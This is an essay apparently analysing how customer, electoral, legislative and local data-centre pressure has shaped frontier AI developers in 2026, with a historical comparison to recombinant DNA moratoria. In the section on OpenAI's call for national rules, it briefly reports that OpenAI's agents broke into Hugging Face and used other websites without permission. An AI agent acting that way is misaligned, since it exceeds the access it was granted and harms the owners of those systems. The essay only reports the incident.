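Surges of support for a company can fade quickly. In 2020 the chief executive of the food company Goya praised President Trump. Trump's critics called for a boycott, and his supporters called for people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used household purchase data and found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks. Most of the extra sales came from new buyers in heavily Republican areas. People can buy beans once to make a point, but someone who moves to Claude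 and learns to use it may well stay. The download figures from one weekend don't measure how many people stayed.

### What customers have changed, and what they haven't

Customers have influenced which models stay available, how those models talk, what developers do with customer data and how a military contract is worded. These are all decisions about direction rather than pace, and no customer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer delay a training run or slow its research.

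Most customers push in the opposite direction, because they want more capable models and leave when a rival has a better one. In his close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz writes that he thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026 partly because people disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Revenue still grew quickly that quarter, but he considered the growth disappointing by the company's standards. When growth slows after a weak model, executives have good reason to hurry the next one.

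The Pentagon also wants new models quickly. Under an AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026, the military aims to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release. His dispute with Anthropic was about who sets the limits on using Claude, and neither side proposed developing it more slowly.

Anthropic said it was delaying its next large training run for security and alignment reasons, and did not cite customers' wishes. Customers may have mattered indirectly, since a company that sells to banks and hospitals would be harmed by a reputation for models that break into other people's systems.

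Large buyers could ask for more than they do. Anthropic's five largest customers could refuse to adopt a new model until an independent evaluator had tested it, and the company would find it hard to ignore the threat of losing a quarter of its revenue. By the concession rule, the customers would be more likely to succeed if they demanded the same of Anthropic's rivals. They would have to use older models for a while, and each would worry that its competitors hadn't agreed to wait.

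Customers would also need to be able to do without a supplier. When the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models in the summer of 2026, the company could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for a model to disappear overnight barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

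## Public opinion, elections and law

Many people who worry about AI have never paid a developer, so they can't put pressure on one by cancelling a subscription. But they can vote, and politicians can pass laws that bind every developer. For public opinion to slow AI down in this way, people must want it slowed, care enough to vote on it and elect politicians who agree. Those politicians must then pass a law, and the law must change what developers do.

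In 2026, most people in the United States wanted AI development to slow down. Few seem to have chosen a candidate mainly for that reason, and Congress had passed no law to slow it by the end of November.

### What Americans say in polls

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found that Americans held more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Pew Research Center surveys, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by June 2026.

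In a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. In another poll that month, by the news agency Reuters and the pollster Ipsos, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, NDTV Profit reports.

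| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question (paraphrased) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally both |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be positive or negative? | 55% positive, 13% negative |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
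| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and put humanity's future at risk? | 62% yes |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| NBC exit poll | Election day, 3 November | Midterm voters | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | About two-thirds more harm |

The early October figure comes from CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

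Poll answers depend somewhat on the wording. Fewer people supported a slowdown than said AI was moving too fast, perhaps because not everyone who thinks so wants someone to slow it down. People also rate AI more favorably when they consider its effect on their own lives. In the ABC poll, 50% called it good for them personally and 49% bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may tell a pollster that AI is bad for society but not feel strongly enough to vote on the issue.

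President Trump's main argument against a slowdown, that China would overtake the United States, is not popular. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the opposite.

### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

In the same September poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the calls to slow down from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and others. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the true change could easily be zero.

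Roughly the same share of voters told Reuters and Ipsos in October 2026 as in August 2025 that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, even though the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' warnings came between the two polls.

One reason may be that most people already agreed. An Economist/YouGov poll reported by Futurism in May 2026 found that 70% thought AI was moving too fast. That figure isn't comparable with AP-NORC's 64% because YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up for it, which is why Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison. Still, it suggests that the public held this view before the executives did.

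Research on "elite cues" suggests another reason, which is that people who know little about an issue often adopt the position of a leader they trust. In a field experiment by Broockman and Butler, *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), American state legislators sent some constituents letters explaining their positions. The recipients moved towards the legislator's view, even when the letter gave hardly any argument. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many followed him in either direction.

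AI executives are not party leaders, and few people trust them. In the September poll, 73% said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Republicans also heard Trump call the danger a hoax the same week. When party leaders and experts disagree, party leaders seem to have more influence. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tracked American concern about the climate from 2002 to 2010. Concern rose and fell with what politicians said and did and with the state of the economy, but hardly at all with efforts to inform people about the science. This is a correlation, and politicians may partly have been following voters.

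The executives' warnings may have mattered more as material for politicians. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used them in his victory speech in November, when he said that tech titans "build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction".

### How much AI mattered in the voting booth

Polls that ask people for their opinions on AI don't measure how much the issue matters to them when they vote. People can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, but to vote based on AI, they have to put it ahead of other issues.

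AI was a more prominent issue in 2026 than in any earlier American election, mostly because of data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. People who opposed having one nearby mostly voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed them too, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

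The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that 39% of voters in CNN's exit poll chose the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These figures add up to 100%, so the question apparently didn't offer AI as an answer. A truck driver who feared that AI would take his job would have had to choose the economy. The poll therefore can't show how many people based their vote on AI.

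Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party has little reason to fear losing votes over an issue if voters think the other party is just as bad.

### Two super PAC networks

AI executives and investors spent heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter safeguards. Both have separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

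| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Dario Amodei and Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

NDTV Profit gives the totals and the numbers of winners, from a count made when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The Bores figures are from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which also cites an independent tracker that found only $79 million of AI spending on House and Senate races. The networks' own totals are higher, probably because they include state elections and other costs. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked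 to Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Leading the Future did much better than Public First when judged by its winners, but it gave mostly to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. A network could win 85% of its races without changing any result by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Public First backed fewer candidates, and the most important contests for both networks were primaries.

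As the public turned against AI, both networks avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election filings up to late October that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

Measuring the money's influence would require knowing how each race would have ended without it. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on political campaigning and estimated that campaign contact and advertising changed almost nobody's choice of candidate in American general elections. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party, so the networks were probably right to spend most of their money there.

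Money spent on safe seats can still help donors get meetings. In another field experiment by the same two researchers, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members. The politician or senior staff took part more than three times as often when the office knew the members were donors.

Politicians who meet with a group don't always support its positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails.

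### Alex Bores and the November results

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future still seemed to have shown politicians that they could lose elections for regulating AI. The crypto industry had used this method in 2024, when its super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars, partly on defeating its critics. But the side that spent more on the Bores race lost it, and local factors, such as the candidates' endorsements and records, could explain the result without AI money.

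Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. Brockman had already given it $25 million that year, but he withdrew a planned second gift of the same amount after heavy criticism from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Brockman's withdrawal was a real concession, because he changed his plans and the network lost a large sum. But the pressure came from his colleagues, and it changed his own political spending, not OpenAI's research.

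In November, Democrats won control of the House and took Senate seats that had looked out of reach. In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

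He may be right, but the results can't prove it. Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up, and CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump by voters angry about the cost of living. The same national swing helped many of Public First's Democrats, and most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, which is an overstatement for 10 wins out of 17.

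Politicians' beliefs about why Graham lost her seat may matter more than the actual cause. If they think her friendship with AI companies lost her the election, they will be more cautious about accepting the companies' help. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said her party's "beat China" message had not resonated where it needed to.

### Whose preferences become law

Besides a majority in the House, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature to become law, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. This makes a federal AI law easier to block than to pass. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI, but a minority of senators can still block it.

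In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied how often the American public gets what it wants. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the preferences of people on middle incomes, people on high incomes (at the 90th percentile) and organised interest groups.

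The preferences of people on middle incomes had almost no effect on policy after controlling for what high earners and interest groups wanted. Policies became law about 18% of the time when one in five high earners supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The political system also favours the status quo. Even changes that 80% of the public wanted happened only about 43% of the time.

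Critics replied that the middle class and the rich mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) added that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people, because their preferences are so similar to those of high earners that the two are hard to separate statistically.

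The critics are more convincing about "the rich" as the study defines them, who are closer in income to successful dentists than to technology billionaires. This dispute matters less for AI, because majorities at every income level in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, so well-paid voters are not obstructing the rest. The study's findings about interest groups and the bias towards doing nothing are more relevant, and the critics mostly did not challenge them.

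The sociologist Paul Burstein is more optimistic about the public's influence, at least on some issues. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), he reviewed earlier studies and concluded that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured it, and more strongly when the issue was salient. But researchers mostly study famous issues, so in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein took a random sample of policy proposals. He found that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues that attract its attention. On other issues, organised interests often didn't get their way either, because most proposals failed with little conflict over them.

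On this evidence, campaigners with 64% public support would gain little by raising it to 70%. They would gain more by convincing politicians that some of those supporters will vote based on the issue.

The obstacles in Congress have also protected state laws. Much of the industry wanted a ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Leading the Future's national rulebook would also need 60 votes in the Senate.

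### What the state laws require

States have passed most American law on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

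New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law much more like California's.

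Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes two laws on outside checks that California added in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for approving independent evaluators, but doesn't require developers to use those evaluators. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

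None of these laws limits how fast a company may train or improve its models. The ban that Hochul removed came closest, because it could have delayed a release. The laws impose procedures, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident, and these affect a company's conduct only if the framework or report embarrasses it into changing something.

The largest developers have taken different positions on these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they followed federal or European ones. Both companies welcomed the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it, while asking for a national law. In spring 2026, OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided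 they had published safety reports.

Voters had little to do with most of this legislation. Legislators wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, before AI was much of an election issue, and negotiations with companies shaped much of the final texts. Public opinion may have limited how much those negotiations could change the bills, since a governor who vetoed every AI bill would have had to explain it to voters.

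### OpenAI asks for national rules

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that the country needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". OpenAI also promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted, and backed four California bills. It had previously declined to endorse some of them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

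OpenAI wanted common tests, independent assessments, security standards and incident reports, but only for the few developers with the resources to train frontier models. It also wanted models to have to pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Of these proposals, this one comes closest to limiting the pace of AI development, because a model that failed could not go on sale, but a company could still train the model and use it internally. OpenAI named no bill at the time. It later backed the independent audits proposed in the federal FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

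This was a clear change of position, but public opinion was probably not the main cause. OpenAI attributed it to a recent jump in capabilities. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Reuters had just reported that the agents had also used more than ten other websites without permission. Polls had been negative for months before that without prompting such a request. In spring 2026, executives at several frontier developers told Axios they were surprised by how negative the polls were, which suggests they hadn't been paying close attention.

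State laws are a more plausible way for voters to influence OpenAI. A company that faces different rules in California, New York and perhaps 20 other states has a reason to want one national law, even a fairly strict one. A national law becomes more urgent for the company if voters elect state legislators who want to regulate AI.

The request placed no burden on OpenAI unless Congress acted on it, and Congress was about to leave Washington to campaign. Altman said on 15 September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He added that pacing was not the same as stopping. Amodei was still asking for a federal law at the end of November.

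Some new members of Congress have already worked on AI legislation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. The House can't enact a law alone, but its committees can order executives to testify and hand over documents without approval from the Senate or the president. Senator Ed Markey has already joked that technology companies will need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas.

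## Local opposition to data centres

Voters who can't get a law through Congress may still be able to stop a data centre near their homes. Frontier developers train and run their models in these buildings, so the pace of AI depends partly on how quickly companies can build them. Residents who persuade a county board to refuse a permit don't need executives to agree with them, whereas boycotts and petitions work only if executives give in.

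Local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays, as the research group Data Center Watch pointed out in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Local officials also face pressure from residents. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, removed two port officials for supporting a $100 million data centre.

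This pressure often reaches frontier developers indirectly, because other companies build many of their data centres. For example, Nscale is building a campus in West Virginia for Anthropic, and Related Digital is building one in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026).

### From proposal to power

A data centre needs land, permission to use it, environmental permits and electricity. Builders usually work on several of these at once, and the rules differ between states.

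| Step | Who decides | How opponents can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City or county | Persuade officials to refuse, pause applications or ban data centres; sue; force a local vote |
| Tax break | Local or state government | Persuade officials to withhold it, which makes the site less profitable |
| Environmental permits | Mainly state agencies | Object to air pollution or water use; press the governor for a halt |
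| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state regulator | Press the state for audits, charges or a pause |
| Construction | Builder, under its permits | Sue or report violations, though by now most of the leverage has gone |

Residents have little direct say over grid connections, but state officials can change the terms. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. In 2026 the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), began studying large connection requests in groups. Most builders had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to join the first group, called Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas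 Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). That comes to $25 million for a 500-megawatt campus.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Heatmap Pro, a data service run by the climate news site Heatmap, found that builders cancelled two data centre projects after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the later figures in dollars.

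Data Center Watch uses a much broader definition that includes projects opponents only delayed. Delayed projects made up $46 billion of the $64 billion in its first report. A third tracker, Relae, counts projects that stopped because of community pushback.

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 2025 | At least 25 | – |
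| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | January–September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | – | About $130 billion |
| Relae | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | – | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

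Data Center Watch's figures come from its own *Q1 2026* (2026), The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

Heatmap Pro's and Relae's figures for the same three months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks its totals are too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Trackers also have to judge why a project ended. Of the 16 cancelled projects Relae counted, local governments formally refused seven and stopped four with zoning bans (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Builders withdrew the other five, some of which may also have lacked a customer or enough power.

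Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. A new campaign's chance of success may be lower, because trackers are more likely to notice organised opposition than a few complaints at a public meeting. Most projects avoid a serious fight. In January 2026 opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, according to Bisnow's *Playing Catch-Up*.

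### Lost capacity and new construction

The projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of power, the usual measure of a data centre's size. By the middle of that year, builders were starting about 5 GW of new capacity every three months, according to Cleanview, which uses satellite images to date construction.

The losses in 2026 are larger. Cleanview estimates that the data centres started so far this year will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, and the cancelled projects total $260 billion, about a quarter as much. The real loss is probably smaller, because companies announce far more than they build and can move a cancelled project to another county. But Heatmap's total leaves out many projects with undisclosed costs.

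Data centre construction starts fell from a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 8.4 GW in the third, but October was the second-busiest month on record. Local opposition may have contributed to the fall, but so may shortages. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 16 GW due to open in 2026 would be late, citing power constraints, scarce grid equipment and opposition.

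The United States has 65 GW of data centres operating and 58 GW under construction, not all of it for AI. Completing the current projects would nearly double capacity, even if no new ones were started. Cleanview notes that a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago, so the refusals of 2026 will mostly affect computing power in about 2028. On these figures, local opposition has not yet had a large effect on total capacity.

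Statewide pauses on new data centres could affect much of the capacity planned in the United States. Nine states, which together hold 41% of that capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Legislators proposed moratoria in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch. New York has since imposed a one-year ban on projects above 50 megawatts, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Техас снял мораторий на 1800 проектов дата-центров* (2026).

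### Amazon gives up a site in Virginia

Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, has about 233 data centre buildings, and taxes on them provide roughly 39% of its budget. In 2026 Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there, about four times its assessed value. County supervisor Juli Briskman said the price reflected zoning that made data centres "a reasonable expectation". Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) compiles these details from reporting by the Washington Post, Bisnow and Fortune.

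In late July Amazon filed a plan for four buildings with more than 800,000 square feet of floor space. Many residents objected, and Briskman promised to fight the plan at every step. By September Phyllis Randall, the chair of the county board, was meeting Amazon because the two sides seemed likely to disagree about what the law allowed on the site. The board also voted that month to pause new data centre applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

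On 20 October Randall announced a settlement. Amazon will never build data centres on the land and will turn most of it over to housing and other uses. It will also give the county 25 acres, worth about $65 million, and $5 million for housing. Amazon said it still disagreed about what the site could legally be used for but preferred an agreement to costly litigation.

Amazon conceded in practice by abandoning, at considerable cost, a plan it had filed less than three months earlier. The prospect of a long legal dispute was enough to make it withdraw, so the county never had to refuse the plan formally.

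The deal hardly affects Amazon's ability to build elsewhere. The price of the campus was less than a thousandth of the $745 billion that the largest data centre operators were expected to invest in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Loudoun could afford to turn Amazon down because its existing data centres bring in about $1.2 billion a year in property tax. A poorer county without data centres might find it harder to refuse.

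### Texas pauses twice

Texas counties generally can't zone land, so opponents there put much of their pressure on the state. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for re-election, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a grid connection and stopped approvals until the audit was finished. Companies had asked ERCOT, the grid operator, for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requests were for data centres. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits.

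| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 3 August | 21 September |
| What stopped | The Batch Zero study; approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more | Air pollution and other state permits |
| Main gaps | Probably about 50 counties outside ERCOT, and sites that generate all their own power | Work under permits that the state had not suspended |
| Status in late November | No public sign that it had ended | Ended 16 November |

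The exemptions from the grid pause are a law firm's interpretation, published in The National Law Review as *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). *Texas Large Loads*, also in The National Law Review, gives the later dates and corrects widespread reports that Texas had lifted the whole pause.

The grid pause was less drastic than it sounded. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned most of the checks and mainly moved them forward. Many of the delayed projects would never have been built anyway. Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, had said in June that much of the requested load would not come to Texas, and in September ERCOT excluded 373 projects totalling 302 GW from Batch Zero.

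The permit pause did not stop all construction or approvals. Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over* quotes a Houston Chronicle review of 14 projects, which found that construction progressed at six or more of them, in some cases without any active permit. Some builders said the state had allowed them to continue. The permit system also kept approving some applications automatically until officials shut it down.

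Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the state's environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities, and the agency started issuing permits again the following Monday. ERCOT had not yet published any findings. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, the owner of xAI, for a $24 billion data centre.

The timing suggests that the permit pause depended on Abbott's need for votes. His successor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. iXBT reports that companies are hurrying to get permits before January, so announcing a pause in advance can briefly speed up development.

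### How builders have responded

Many builders now offer to pay for the electricity infrastructure they need, and some states require it. Meta agreed to buy 7 GW for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, and the utility, Entergy, claims the payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract under which large users would pay the full cost of their connection facilities.

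Others generate their own power, which can let them avoid the queue to connect to the grid and, in Texas, probably the grid pause. Chevron is building a plant for Microsoft that doesn't use the grid, Kern reports. But most of these plants burn gas, which gives neighbours another reason to object. According to Tom's Hardware, xAI's Colossus 2 data centre drew criticism for running 59 gas turbines without permits near predominantly Black communities in Mississippi.

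Builders also offer local benefits. The day after Amazon's settlement, Trump urged them to pay communities or individual residents a "dividend". In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's Stargate project has a large campus, Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city. According to the Texas Tribune, running the campus takes about 100 people. Rents have risen by nearly 50%.

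ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked the companies behind more than 400 data centre projects to let it publish their energy use, water use and noise levels. By 3 December companies had agreed for only six projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought that some companies were reluctant to reveal exact locations and offered to name only the county.

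### Bills, water and noise

Most local opponents are not trying to slow AI down. Data Center Watch found that opponents on the left often raised environmental concerns and those on the right often objected to tax breaks, while both groups worried about electricity. That last worry has some basis, since Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade.

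Companies can meet many of local opponents' demands by spending money. A company can pay for power lines, cool its chips with less water or build farther from houses, and still train the same models. By the concession rule, companies should agree to these measures much more readily than to any limit on training.

Opponents' motives matter less when they would reject a data centre whatever compensation they were offered, because a county's refusal over noise blocks as much computing power as a refusal over AI risk. By August 2026, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, compared with a roughly even split a year earlier, according to a Heatmap Pro and Embold Research poll reported in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). If that many people refuse compensation, and several large states impose pauses without major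 loopholes, builders could run short of sites.

Even then, a shortage would limit total computing power, but each frontier developer would still decide how to use its share. A developer could protect its training runs by raising prices or serving fewer customers. A state could in principle attach conditions about training to a permit, such as an independent test of any model trained on the site, but the Texas audit covered electricity, water, tax breaks, ownership, noise, light and traffic. Local officials would also struggle to enforce a condition on training, because they can't see from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

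## Elite and public pressure in four other industries

Outsiders have won most of their concessions from AI developers since 2023, so it is too early to know which will last. Disputes over genetic engineering, nuclear power and eggs have run longer, and some threatened a company's main product.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, and to copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Some colleagues feared that bacteria carrying such genes might escape and infect people. After Berg described his research at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 scientists stayed up until midnight discussing its hazards and prospects, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

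In July 1974 Berg and a small group of prominent scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one would give bacteria a resistance gene that their species didn't already have, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The group acknowledged that the danger was only potential. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

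In February 1975 about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar on the Californian coast. They replaced most of the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Almost all of this influence came from elites rather than the public. Under the concession rule, it was also a small concession, because most of the postponed experiments waited about seven months, rivals waited too, and no company yet had a product to sell. The NIH could later enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. It began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as researchers found less danger than they had feared.

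### Cambridge imposes its own moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. On 8 June 1976 a local weekly, the Boston Phoenix, put the plan on its cover under the words "Biohazards at Harvard". Within weeks Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, called a public hearing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. He told the university's scientists to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople like him (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976)).

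On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by critics of the research, criticized the moratorium for covering only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, P3 and P4. Research that the NIH considered less dangerous continued at Harvard and MIT. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, this time unanimously, according to Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

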